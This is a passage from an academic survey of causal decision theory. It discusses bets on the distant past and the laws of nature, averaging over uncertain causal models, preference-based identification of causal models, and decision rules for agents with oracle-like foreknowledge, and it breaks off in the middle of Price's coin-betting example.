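4. If certain things would have been true, then so would anything that necessarily follows from them.

These claims can't all be correct. The initial conditions and the absence of miracles together entail everything that actually happens, including your choice of a. So by claims 1, 2 and 4, everything would have been just as it is, which contradicts claim 3.

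Standard theories of counterfactuals include claim 4, and giving up claim 3 would mean that nothing depends on what you choose. That leaves claims 1 and 2 as the ones that could be given up. Lewis gave up claim 1 and held that if you had chosen differently, a small miracle would have occurred just beforehand. Cian Dorr gives up claim 2 and holds that the past would have differed all the way back to the initial conditions, though the differences could have been microscopic until shortly before your choice.

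McNamara observes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that several authors have turned this into counterexamples to the classic, counterfactual version of CDT. The best known are Arif Ahmed's.

### A bet on the distant past

In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed (2010) imagines that Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. Suzie accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

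| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. She knows this and is certain of determinism. Hedden's bets on the initial state and the laws are a variant of this case.

Because P specifies the actual laws, whether it is true in some other possible world depends only on what that world was like in 10 million BC, which Suzie can't affect. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1.

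But Suzie also knows that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she will lose $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she will win $1. A bookmaker could repeatedly take a dollar from every CDT agent willing to play. Ahmed reports that everyone who heard the example preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory does not really recommend Bet 1.

One way to defend that claim is to reply, as Gallow did to Hedden, that some of the results are impossible, so Suzie is really choosing between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed answers that CDT can't ignore the other two results. Before she decides, Suzie gives P some probability, and if nothing she does can affect P, she must give it the same probability when she supposes that she takes Bet 1. CDT must therefore give the $10 prize some weight.

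Another response is that her choice does influence the past, at least on theories that define a cause as anything an agent can use to control something else. Ahmed accepts that this would rescue CDT, but only by making every action a cause of its own causes.

A causal decision theorist could also repeat the interventionist's reply and say that if determinism is true, Suzie has no free choice for the theory to evaluate. Ahmed answers with a version of the case in which the laws leave her choice open. Suppose some fact Q about the distant past has a 20% probability if she takes the first bet and an 80% probability if she takes the second. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT prefers the first bet because its payoff is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people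 who take the second gain 20 cents on average.

This version looks a lot like Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, which people disagree about. Ahmed claimed that Suzie's case had an advantage over Newcomb's problem because everyone had the same intuition about Suzie, but that advantage is less clear in this version.

Schwarz doubts that the original case is any different. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he asks how Billy would find out whether P is true. If Billy watches Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on whether she raises it, and CDT recommends Bet 2. To avoid this, we could suppose that there is no bet and that Suzie would like P to be true but also enjoys raising her hand. P is then much like a prediction that she will lower it. Schwarz is inclined to say that she should raise her hand, as she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He finds bets on the laws themselves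 much harder for CDT.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow adapts Ahmed's cases into a pair of bets. In one, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that miracles never happen.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet a, which you are certain will pay $10. But suppose Lewis is right about what would have happened otherwise. If you take a, you get $10, but taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If you take b, you get $1, but taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Bet b pays more than a in both cases, so CDT recommends it.

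Dorr's view avoids this result but fails for the other bet. That bet has the same payoffs and is about whether the initial conditions were c, a particular state that you are certain was actual. If the initial conditions would have been different had you chosen differently, CDT again recommends b.

Gallow uses causal models to keep both the laws and the past fixed. For the bet on miracles, the model has three variables: your choice, whether there is a miracle, and your winnings. Arrows run from the first two to your winnings, but no arrow runs from your choice to whether there is a miracle. Suppose you take a. To find what would have happened had you taken b, we set your choice to b and leave the miracle variable at "no". You would have won $1. A similar model, with the initial conditions in place of miracles, gives the same answer for the other bet. CDT now correctly recommends bet a in both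 cases.

Gallow also has to show that these models are correct, since anyone can draw a model without an arrow. The account of influence is roughly that one variable influences another if, in all possibilities close to the actual one, the value of the first determines the value of the second, and the second varies with the first. Your choice does not influence miracles in this sense. If nearby possibilities generally involve small miracles, as Lewis thought, then taking bet a is compatible both with a miracle and with no miracle, because the nearby possibilities include the actual world and slightly different ones. If they generally involve a different past, no miracle occurs whichever bet you take, so there is no variation for your choice to explain.

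Gallow also requires that every combination of values in a correct model be possible. This rules out a model that includes your choice, miracles and the initial conditions, because you can't choose b if the initial conditions are c and there is no miracle. Claims 1 and 2 are therefore true in separate models, and no correct model combines them. Gallow gives up claim 4, and the theory doesn't settle whether "there would have been a miracle or a different past" is true.

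CDT therefore gives no advice if someone offers the same payoffs on the combined proposition that there are no miracles and the initial conditions were c. Gallow defends this by questioning whether the combination is outside your control, even though each part of it is. If you leave a coin unflipped, you couldn't have made it land heads and you couldn't have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by flipping it. Gallow isn't sure which bet is rational. But the reason for taking bet a in the separate cases was that you were certain it would pay $10 and b would pay $1, and you are just as certain in the combined case.

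The construction is also incompatible with Joyce's version of CDT, in which the beliefs you adopt when supposing an act must obey the laws of probability. If "no miracle" and "initial conditions c" each have probability 1, so does their combination, which leaves no probability for choosing b. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues more generally that no theory based on supposition gives the answers a causal decision theorist wants in both a bet on the laws and a related case. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, also blames the standard treatment of counterfactuals rather than CDT. One of its two repairs adds impossible worlds to those the standard treatment considers.

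Gallow's models do not settle Suzie's bet either. The problem in her case came from holding the past fixed, which is what Gallow wants to do. If nearby possibilities involve small miracles, her choice doesn't influence P, and CDT still recommends Bet 1. If they involve a different past, P is true in every nearby possibility where she takes Bet 2 and false in every one where she takes Bet 1, so by Gallow's test her choice influences whether P is true. CDT then recommends Bet 2, but only because Suzie can affect a fact about the world in 10 million BC. A causal decision theorist who finds that incredible has to defend Bet 1, as Schwarz is inclined to do, or deny that the theory applies to Suzie.

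## Not knowing which causal model is right

Few people have to worry about 10 million BC when they make a choice, but almost everyone has to choose without knowing exactly what causes what. Susan was in that position when the same statistics fitted two models. Smoking was worth −22.5 and abstaining −27.5 if a gene was responsible for the cancer, and −36 and −14 if smoking was. She can still have an opinion about which model is correct. Let p be her probability that smoking is harmless. The obvious thing to do is to average over the two models:

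Smoking: −22.5p − 36(1 − p)

Abstaining: −27.5p − 14(1 − p)

Smoking is better if p is above 22/27, or about 81%. If p is one half, smoking is worth −29.25 and abstaining −20.75, so she should abstain. If she could find out which model was correct before deciding, she would smoke in one case and abstain in the other, for an average of −18.25. She should therefore be willing to give up to 2.5 units of utility to find out.

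This calculation uses Susan's probability for each model before she takes her choice into account. If she conditioned on her choice, she would instead use her probability for each model given that she intervenes to smoke. The two probabilities can differ even if she is certain that smoking has no effect on cancer.

### How an intervention becomes evidence

Stern noticed the problem, and Schwarz gives a short derivation of it. Suppose an agent is certain that she is intervening. Let I be 1 if she intervenes to smoke and 0 if she intervenes to abstain, and let O be 1 if she gets cancer. She is also certain that neither affects the other and that nothing causes both. But she is undecided between two hypotheses about the chances:

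| | H₁ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability for the hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that I = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that O = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that O = 1, given I = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last two rows are the same because I and O are independent under each hypothesis. The derivation relies on Lewis's Principal Principle, the principle that our degrees of belief should match the chances when we know them.

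1. Her probability for I = 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Her probability for O = 1 is also 0.5.
2. By Bayes' theorem, her probability for H₁ given I = 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for H₂.
3. Her probability for O = 1 given I = 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The same steps give a 0.18 probability of cancer if she intervenes to abstain. With Susan's utilities, smoking would then be worth 5 − 82 = −77 and abstaining −18, so an agent who conditions on her intervention will abstain, even though she is certain that smoking cannot affect whether she gets cancer.

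The arithmetic is correct. Her decision to smoke is evidence for H₁, and cancer is likely if H₁ is true. Schwarz adds that the argument doesn't depend on a separate variable for the intervention, since a correlation between the hypotheses and the act itself would cause the same problem.

Stern's *The Chances of Choices* has a more intuitive example, Dueling Meteorologists. You are certain that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on 31 July have no causal connection. You know that one of two meteorologists has the chances right, but you have no idea which. The pessimist gives each event a chance of 0.8, the optimist gives each 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. Your probability of bad air in Shanghai is therefore 0.6.

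On the day, you see rain in New Orleans. This raises the probability that the pessimist is right from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two thirds. Your probability of bad air in Shanghai should then rise from 0.6 to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is also two thirds, even though the weather in New Orleans doesn't affect the air in Shanghai.

In case readers suspect that the two events have some remote common cause, Stern says the example works just as well if we replace the bad air with a European team winning the next World Cup.

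In general, if w is the probability of H₁, the correlation that comes from mixing two hypotheses is

P(I and O) − P(I) × P(O) = w(1 − w) × (difference in the chance of I) × (difference in the chance of O)

This is 0.16 in Schwarz's example and 0.04 for the meteorologists. It is zero if the hypotheses agree about either chance, so an agent who knew the chance of her own choice could safely condition on that choice. Stern has since argued that genuine choices meet a requirement of this kind.

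### What goes wrong for Meek and Glymour

Meek and Glymour relied on the causal Markov condition to derive causal advice from conditioning. The two examples show that the condition can hold for the chances in every model an agent takes seriously and still fail for her degrees of belief. Uncertainty about the model can also undermine Huber's result that intervening is a kind of conditioning, because learning of the intervention may then change the probabilities of the exogenous settings.

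Meek and Glymour's diagnosis of the dispute between CDT and EDT fails too, because the two theories can recommend different acts even when the agent is certain that she is intervening. If her choice is a sign that H₁ is true, that counts against it in EDT but not in CDT, because the choice doesn't affect which hypothesis is true. Schwarz notes that conditioning on an intervention therefore differs from supposing an act in Joyce's sense, unless the agent is certain of the chances.

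### Stern's remedy

Stern proposed a solution in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), which also forms a chapter of the 2016 dissertation. The agent evaluates the act within each model, and then averages the results using her prior probabilities for the models:

U(x) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over y of P_K(y | do(x)) × V(x, y)]

Here P_K is the chance distribution in model K. This is Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Stern later generalized it for agents who may not be intervening. Each model's graph and chance distribution must together satisfy the causal Markov condition. An agent considering two graphs, with two distributions for each, has four hypotheses to weigh.

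In Schwarz's example, the probability of cancer is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever act the agent evaluates, so smoking is worth −45 and abstaining −50. Smoking is better by 5 under each hypothesis, so she doesn't need the weights to choose. She would need them if some of her models included an arrow from smoking to cancer, as in the calculation that gave the threshold of 81%.

A hypothesis that includes the chance of the agent's own decision may seem odd. Someone who knows she has a 90% chance of deciding to smoke might wonder what is left for her to decide. Stern suggests letting a hypothesis cover a set of distributions, so that this chance, which the formula never uses, can stay open.

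Stern presents the theory as an improvement on Pearl's, which uses the probability of y given do(x) without separating the models. This criticism is fair if do(x) is an event that the agent conditions on. But Pearl also treats do(x) as an instruction to alter a model, and an agent with several models can alter each one and average the results using her prior weights, which gives Stern's formula. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, use Pearl's notation this way. They argue that an agent in a causal environment satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms of rational preference exactly when she acts as if maximising this average for some probability distribution over causal models.

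The agent should use the prior weights only to choose an act, and revise them once she has acted and seen what happened. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who, in each period, intervenes, observes some of the effects and updates her beliefs about the structural equations. Once Susan knows both her act and its result, she can learn from both.

### Small worlds

Stern also wanted to answer Joyce's objection to Lewis's theory, which is that no one can hold a full dependency hypothesis in mind, let alone judge how probable it is. People make decisions in what Joyce, following Savage, calls small worlds, where they describe their options and circumstances only roughly. Joyce's own solution was imaging.

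Lewis suggested using each ordinary counterfactual as shorthand for all the full hypotheses compatible with it. Stern, following Ellery Eells, objects that this gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Susan ignores the gene because she can't change her genes, and she doesn't need an opinion about which reading of counterfactuals is correct.

Causal models offer another shorthand, because a correct model can leave out a great deal. Susan can omit her hair colour and the steps by which the gene leads to cancer. If the gene works by changing what people like to eat, a model with no variable for diet is still correct, and it stands for all the more detailed models that agree with it. But she can't omit the gene, or any other common cause of two of the model's variables.

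Stern admits that this is still a lot to ask. An ideally rational agent would include anything she thought might be a common cause, and would divide her belief between models where it is one and models where it isn't. Stern allows that real people may sometimes have to fall short of this.

She also can't save effort by merging models that differ only in their chances. If Susan merged H₁ and H₂, her intervention and the cancer would be correlated within the merged hypothesis, and the problem that Stern set out to solve would return. The merged hypothesis would also violate the requirement that each hypothesis satisfy the causal Markov condition, because nothing in the graph explains the correlation. So the agent may need many models, though each can be small.

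### Whether the theory still needs interventions

In Stern's formula, the prior weights remove any correlation between the act and the models, and do(x) removes any correlation between the act and its causes within a model. When Schwarz divided Newcomb's problem into one hypothesis with the opaque box certainly full and another with it certainly empty, the weights alone removed both correlations, which made interventions redundant. As causal models, the two hypotheses have the same graph but different chances.

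A conversation with Stern changed Schwarz's mind about how easy this is. In *IDT again*, Schwarz explains that the two models break the Minimality Condition, a standard rule of causal modelling. The rule forbids idle arrows, which are arrows we can delete from a graph while still satisfying the causal Markov condition. If the opaque box is certainly empty, it is empty with probability 1 whatever the forecast was. The arrow from the forecast to the box is then idle, even though it represents the mechanism that determined whether the box was filled.

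If we model the contents as still depending on the forecast even though their probability is 1, then taking one box is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, which is evidence that the box is full. The model then contains the unwanted correlation again. Preventing this would require conditional probabilities that run in only one direction, which standard causal models don't have.

Schwarz concludes that anyone who uses standard models and knows the predictor's success rate should probably treat Newcomb's problem as a single hypothesis. The prior weights then make no difference, and the recommended choice depends on whether the agent's decision is independent of the forecast. The agent can hardly believe that it is, because she expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. So Stern's theory would let the correlation between decision and forecast influence her choice too. This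 left Schwarz more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory at all.

That seems too pessimistic, because the trouble comes from putting the contents of the box into the chances. In a model made of equations, a dependency hypothesis can instead be a setting of the exogenous variables, or a group of settings. One such setting might make the forecast "two boxes" and the opaque box empty. The arrow from the forecast to the box still matters, because the box's equation specifies that it would have been full if the forecast had been different. To work out what would follow from an act that the setting does not produce, the agent has to replace the equation for her choice. This replacement is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so interventions are still needed here, although nobody has to be able to carry one out.

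### Leaving the probabilities indeterminate

Another way to avoid the correlation is not to mix the hypotheses. In *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019) want a causal model's graph to represent an agent's beliefs about causes, and its interventional probabilities to represent her degrees of belief when she supposes an intervention. Mixing makes this difficult, so they allow her beliefs to be indeterminate, representing them by a set of probability distributions instead of one.

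In Schwarz's example, the set could contain just the two distributions from H₁ and H₂. The probability of cancer is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and neither figure changes if she intervenes to smoke. The set must not contain mixtures of the two, because intervention and cancer are correlated in them. Many theorists of indeterminate probability, including Isaac Levi, have held that a set containing two distributions should also contain every mixture of them, but Zhang and colleagues drop that requirement.

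Stern agrees that people may sometimes have indeterminate beliefs, but objects that they may also have precise ones. If you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, you may surely be 75% confident that it will land heads. Most defenders of indeterminate probabilities accept that if you have precise probabilities for the candidate distributions, as you do with the meteorologists, you should average the distributions using those probabilities as weights.

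Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they haven't made up their minds about this case. They think it would be unreasonable to ignore an agent's probabilities for the members of the set, but that averaging the members into one distribution would lose something. They suggest that the set and the probabilities over it may together represent her beliefs. This is close to Stern's theory, which also keeps the models separate and applies the weights only at the end.

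The weights matter when the best act differs between models. Susan should smoke if the gene is responsible and abstain if smoking is responsible. If she has both models but no weights, a common rule for indeterminate probabilities permits any option that is best under at least one model in her set, so she may do either. With weights, the 81% threshold determines which she should do.

In *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models*, Kinney points out that independence can mean several things when probabilities are indeterminate. Kinney argues that none of these meanings gives a compelling basis for reading an imprecise Bayesian network causally, and that the causal Markov and Minimality conditions do not carry over easily to such networks.

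### Reading a model off an agent's preferences

The problem so far has been how the agent should use her beliefs about causal models, which were taken as given. An observer who sees only her preferences has the reverse problem of recovering a causal model from them. Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024) shows when her preferences are enough to do this.

Halpern and Piermont assume that the observer knows how the agent ranks interventions on any of the endogenous variables, including conditional interventions such as "if the meat is rare, set the flame to high; otherwise do nothing". The agent's indifference between two interventions can then reveal her causal beliefs. Suppose a cook with the igniter on is indifferent between setting the gas to high and setting both the gas and the flame to high. Presumably she thinks the high gas would produce a high flame anyway. Halpern and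 Piermont define what she thinks an intervention would bring about by this kind of indifference, and state most of their axioms in terms of it.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | If two lists of actions amount to the same interventions, equally often, in every possible state, the actions on one list cannot all be at least as good as their counterparts with one strictly better |
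| Model Uniqueness | For each setting of the exogenous variables, at most one complete assignment of values matters to her preferences |
| Definiteness | After any intervention, every other variable has some value |
| Centeredness | Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else |
| Recursivity | No variable affects itself through a loop |

An agent's preferences satisfy these five axioms if and only if there is a causal model without loops, a probability distribution P over settings u of the exogenous variables, and a utility function V over complete outcomes, such that she ranks each action A by

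sum over u of P(u) × V(outcome of A in u)

This is the interventional average again, but derived from preferences instead of assumed.

More than one model may fit an agent's preferences. If the cook doesn't care how high the flame is or how the meat turns out, she will be indifferent to every extra intervention on the flame, and an observer can't learn from her indifference what she thinks the gas does. To rule this out, Halpern and Piermont strengthen Definiteness so that exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test in every state that matters to her preferences. The model is unique, for the exogenous settings that matter to her, if and only if this stronger axiom holds. An observer can therefore discover only the causal beliefs that affect the agent's preferences.

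Model Uniqueness also excludes uncertainty about the equations, which Susan has. We can sometimes get around this by adding an exogenous variable for whether smoking is harmful and letting the equation for cancer depend on it. Her doubt about the model then becomes doubt about the value of a variable, which the theorem allows. But this won't work if she is unsure whether a lesion causes smoking or smoking causes the lesion, because Recursivity forbids loops across all states taken together, and those two possibilities form a loop.

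The theorem also requires preferences about interventions that no one could perform, such as one on Susan's genes. The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that identifying a model is harder when the analyst sees only choices among actions. Researchers can instead ask people for their interventional probabilities, but they need to ask about more than isolated links. People's answers about single changes may fit a causal graph even if their beliefs about direct, indirect and total effects are inconsistent with one another.

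## Knowing something about the outcome in advance

Susan has known too little so far, but decision theorists also study agents who seem to know too much, because they have learned about an effect of an act before choosing whether to perform it. The information comes from an oracle, a crystal ball or a time traveller, and Stern calls choices made with it "exotic". These cases are useful even to people who don't believe in oracles, because they distinguish between rules for combining evidence with intervention that otherwise lead to the same choices. Some people also trust psychics, and a theory of rational choice should cover their decisions.

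### Intervening first or conditioning first

In Stern's first medical case, smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and no gene is involved. Susan would enjoy smoking, and an oracle tells her that her lungs will blacken. Should she smoke?

Suppose that lungs blacken in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and that cancer develops in 50% of people with black lungs and 5% of people with clear ones. As before, smoking is worth 5 to Susan and cancer is worth −100. Without the oracle, her probability of cancer would be 0.455 if she smoked and 0.095 if she abstained, so she should abstain. With the oracle, whether she should smoke depends on the order in which she does two things.

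| Order | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on black lungs, then intervene | 5 − 45.5 = −40.5 | −9.5 |
| Intervene, then condition on black lungs | 5 − 50 = −45 | −50 |

In the first row, the intervention recalculates everything downstream of the act from its usual probabilities. That includes her lungs, so the recalculation discards the oracle's news. In the second row, she alters the model first and then rules out every possibility in which her lungs stay clear. The probability of cancer is then 0.5 for both acts, so smoking is better by the 5 units of pleasure it gives.

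Hitchcock recommends the second order. If e is the evidence, the rule is to maximise

sum over y of P(y | do(x), e) × V(x, y)

where P(y | do(x), e) comes from intervening and then conditioning. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals puts the evidence first, since nobody actually intervened. On Hitchcock's view, an agent who chooses does intervene, so the oracle's news is about a world that already includes her intervention.

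Gallow proves in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that the order of the two operations makes no difference for ordinary evidence, which concerns only variables that are not downstream of the act.

### The Library of Alexandria

One of the counterexamples to CDT in Egan's paper involves a time machine. You can send a fleet of fire engines back to the Library of Alexandria just before it burns down, or you can go back yourself and steal one precious book. Historical records show that the library burned down. Egan thinks you should steal the book, since you already know that the fire engines would not save the library.

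Hitchcock models the outcome as a variable with three values: no books saved, one book saved, or all books saved. The records rule out only the last. Suppose fire engines would ordinarily save the whole library half the time and nothing otherwise, and you would get away with your book 80% of the time. If the library is worth 1,000 and the book is worth 1, an agent who ignored the records would value the fire engines at 500 and the theft at 0.8. Under Hitchcock's rule, the fire engines are worth 0, because the only outcome left after that intervention is that nothing is saved. The theft is still worth 0.8, so the rule gives Egan's answer.

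### Common effects

Hitchcock's rule has a problem when the foreseen fact has a second cause. Suppose Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with different food suppliers. Each meal has a 10% chance of being contaminated, independently of the other, and she falls ill exactly when at least one of them is. Before she knows whether she is ill, learning whether lunch was contaminated would not change the probability that dinner was. When she finds herself ill the next day, the probability that dinner was contaminated rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. If she then learns that lunch was fine, it rises to 100%.

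Fiona's illness is a collider, a variable where two arrows on a path meet. Two independent causes of a collider become evidence about each other once we learn something about the collider or its effects. This is consistent with the causal Markov condition, which guarantees that the causes are independent only while the collider is unknown.

Colliders create a new kind of Newcomb problem. On Muggsy's planet, one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, while another makes them short and prone to lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short, and he finds smoking unpleasant. Abstaining would be evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, and so that the cancer gene made him short. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke. Interventionists can ignore this correlation, because intervening on his smoking breaks the link between the smoking gene and the act. They can safely take his height into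 account, because his choice does not affect it.

The problem arises when the collider is an effect of the act. Stern's second medical case adds to the first a gene that blackens people's lungs but also makes them less susceptible to cancer. Once Susan knows that her lungs will blacken, intervening to abstain makes it more probable that the gene is responsible, which is good news. Under Hitchcock's rule, this is a reason to abstain, although she cannot affect her genes.

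Some real statistics have this structure. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die than those whose mothers did not. This is because the other causes of low birth weight are often more dangerous, not because smoking protects the babies. But if an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, then under Hitchcock's rule she has a reason to take up smoking.

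### The fallen door

Nevin Climenhaga's example, which Stern calls Fallen Door, is simpler. Tonight a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, break down its door and steal everything he can. If the door is already down, he will walk in. Your infallible crystal ball shows that your front door will be broken tomorrow morning. Should you kick the door down yourself, even though it would hurt your foot a little?

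Suppose that a kick always works and that nothing else breaks doors.

| | You kick the door | You do not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the door comes down | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Probability that it comes down and he burgles you | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Probability that he burgles you, given that it comes down | 1/1,000 | 1 |

If a burglary is worth −1,000 and a sore foot −5, Hitchcock's rule assigns −5 − 1 = −6 to kicking and −1,000 to not kicking. The gap doesn't depend much on the assumption about other causes. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a storm or a drunk would break the door, the probability of burglary without a kick would be about 0.91, and not kicking would be worth about −909.

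So the rule recommends kicking down your own door. But the burglar chooses by rolling a die, and your kick has no influence on the roll. A causal decision theorist should therefore advise you not to kick the door. Stern argues that a theory meant to capture causal reasoning has to recommend this, but he takes no side on whether the advice is right.

### Treating the foreseen fact as an intervention

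Stern's repair is to intervene twice. If f is the foreseen fact, the agent maximises

sum over y of P(y | do(x), do(f)) × V(x, y)

For the fallen door, do(f) removes the arrows from your kick and from the burglar to the door. The door is down whatever either of you does, so its state carries no information about the burglar. The probability of burglary is 1/1,000 whether or not you kick. Kicking is worth −6 and not kicking −1, so you should not kick. In the second medical case, the same step separates Susan's black lungs from the gene, so she should smoke.

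The repair always prevents the unwanted correlation. Conditioning on a variable can correlate the act with something else only if that variable is an effect of both (a collider) or an effect of such an effect. An intervention that fixes the foreseen fact is not an effect of the act, so conditioning on the intervention cannot correlate the act with anything.

It is less clear why an agent should reason this way. The crystal ball showed you that the door would be down, not that it would come down for reasons independent of you and the burglar, and Bayesians normally require us to condition on exactly what we have learned. Stern answers with a conception of choice from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that for the person deliberating, "what we do affects only the probability of the future". We treat our present choice as irrelevant to whatever we regard as settled. Usually only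 past and present facts are settled, and an ordinary intervention is enough to make the choice irrelevant to them. An oracle also settles a future fact, so the agent has to make her choice irrelevant to that fact too.

On this view, a genuine choice must be independent both of its usual causes and of everything the agent has evidence about. Stern says that while you deliberate, you should consider only the possibilities in which the door falls for independent reasons, but doesn't claim that you should believe it will fall for such reasons. Stern admits that someone could use this as an argument against CDT, since getting its verdicts this way may mean giving up ordinary conditioning.

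Removing the arrows can also discard information that the agent needs. Suppose you could also hide your valuables, which is worth −50 and would protect you completely. You don't intend to kick the door, so given what the crystal ball showed, the burglar is almost certainly coming and you should hide them. But on Stern's rule the probability of burglary is still 1/1,000, so doing nothing is worth −1 and you should do nothing. If you were unable to kick the door, its state would not depend on your choice, so Stern would let you condition on it in the ordinary way, and you should then hide your valuables. It is strange that whether you should hide them depends on whether you can kick the door, since you shouldn't kick it anyway. Stern acknowledges that the repair may give counterintuitive verdicts when it breaks a link between the foreseen fact and background circumstances that affect what an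 act will cause, and leaves the problem open.

Foreknowledge can also be uncertain. Suppose lungs can be clear, moderately black or severely black, and the oracle says only that Susan's will be black. An intervention has to set one definite value, which the oracle hasn't given. Conditioning on "moderately or severely black" would bring back the correlation with the gene. Stern suggests an outside influence that rules out clear lungs but leaves the other two values open, so that smoking can still affect how black the lungs become. But many such influences are possible, and they divide the probability between the two values differently. Stern and Stephan Hartmann have been working on a principle for choosing among them. It would select the distribution closest to the original among those that keep the probabilities of the fact's other causes unchanged. The Alexandria case needs such a principle,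 since the records don't show whether someone stole a book.

The repair may also have a use in ordinary life. Suppose a scan shows that Susan's lungs are already black, and she consults a published model that includes smoking, the gene, cancer and the later state of the lungs, but not their present state. Since black lungs stay black, she can enter her evidence, but only as a value of the later variable. Conditioning on that value gives her a spurious reason to abstain, which she avoids if she sets the value by intervention. The intervention describes her evidence correctly here because neither her coming choice nor anything else in the model is the source of her knowledge. Doctors and policymakers face the same task whenever they fit a general model to a particular case.

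### Gallow: no new problem for causal decision theory

Gallow thinks neither new rule is needed. Gallow says you have foreknowledge if you know something at least partly about the future and the future events themselves caused your belief. Knowing that it will snow next winter does not count, because the future snow did not cause your belief. An agent with foreknowledge should condition on all her evidence, including the oracle's news, and then ask what each act would bring about.

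This is the evidence-first order, which earlier discarded the news. Gallow avoids that result by placing two requirements on what an act would bring about. If the agent performs the act, what it would bring about is what actually happens. If something is causally independent of her choice, it would be the same if she chose differently.

The second requirement matters for bets. Suppose you can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle tells you it will land tails. The coin's fall doesn't depend on whether you bet, so we should hold it fixed, and the bet is then certain to lose $50. If we worked out what would happen from the chances alone, we would expect an average gain of $25 and wrongly advise you to bet.

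Another of Gallow's cases distinguishes this theory from Hitchcock's. Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister, with a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other. You can put a decorative sticker on either present, and an oracle tells you that whichever present you put it on will contain the toy. If the toy is worth 1 to you, then under Hitchcock's rule putting the sticker on your own present has a value of 1 and putting it on your sister's has a value of 0. Under CDT the two options have equal value, because the sticker doesn't change what is inside the presents.

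To defend the indifference, Gallow imagines someone who can see into the presents watching your sister make the same choice. Suppose she would pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present. If the toy is in hers, she would have had it without paying, and if it is in yours, paying won't move it, so the observer sees her wasting $90 either way. This will not persuade a supporter of EDT, who can reply that your sister has to choose with the information she has. But it shows that Hitchcock's rule departs from causal reasoning.

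Gallow also uses the case as another counterexample to Meek and Glymour's diagnosis of the dispute between EDT and CDT. Even if everyone agreed that placing the sticker was an intervention, EDT would favour your own present and CDT would not.

In the first medical case, Gallow objects to the claim that Susan's lungs will blacken whatever she does. Susan knows that they will blacken, but not that they would blacken if she abstained. With the figures used above, suppose she is sure that she will smoke. Smoking is worth −45. If she abstained, her lungs would have only a 10% chance of blackening, so abstaining is worth −9.5 and she should abstain. Suppose instead that she is sure she will abstain. Then her lungs will blacken without cigarettes, so abstaining is worth −50. Smoking would not add to her risk of cancer, so she should smoke. CDT therefore recommends whichever act she doesn't expect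 to perform. Gallow considers this a defect of CDT, but one that CDT also has in cases without oracles.

Gallow's version of the case assumes that hardly anything but smoking blackens lungs, so the oracle has in effect told Susan that she will smoke. Gallow thinks it would still be irrational for her to smoke, because the cigarettes would probably be what kills her. If she finds herself abstaining, she should start to doubt the oracle. Gallow compares her to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting. That person can't use this knowledge to justify staying in bed, because he would no longer have it if he got up.

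Stern's rule does hold such knowledge fixed, and as a result it can permit the worse option. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If we fix that fact by intervention, you will be $100 richer whichever you take, so Stern's rule permits you to take the $1. Stern replies that if you are certain that your wealth will result from your choice, you have no genuine choice, and standards of rationality do not apply. This reply is hard to accept, because you can still pick up either sum, and you should obviously pick up the $100.

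### Price: causal dependence from the agent's point of view

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, draws a more radical conclusion. Suppose you can bet for free on a fair coin, and a correct bet on heads wins $100 while a correct bet on tails wins $50. Going by the chances, the expected value of betting on heads is $50 and of betting on tails $25. But a source who can see the future tells you that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails 99% of the time. Given this information, the expected values are $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails.

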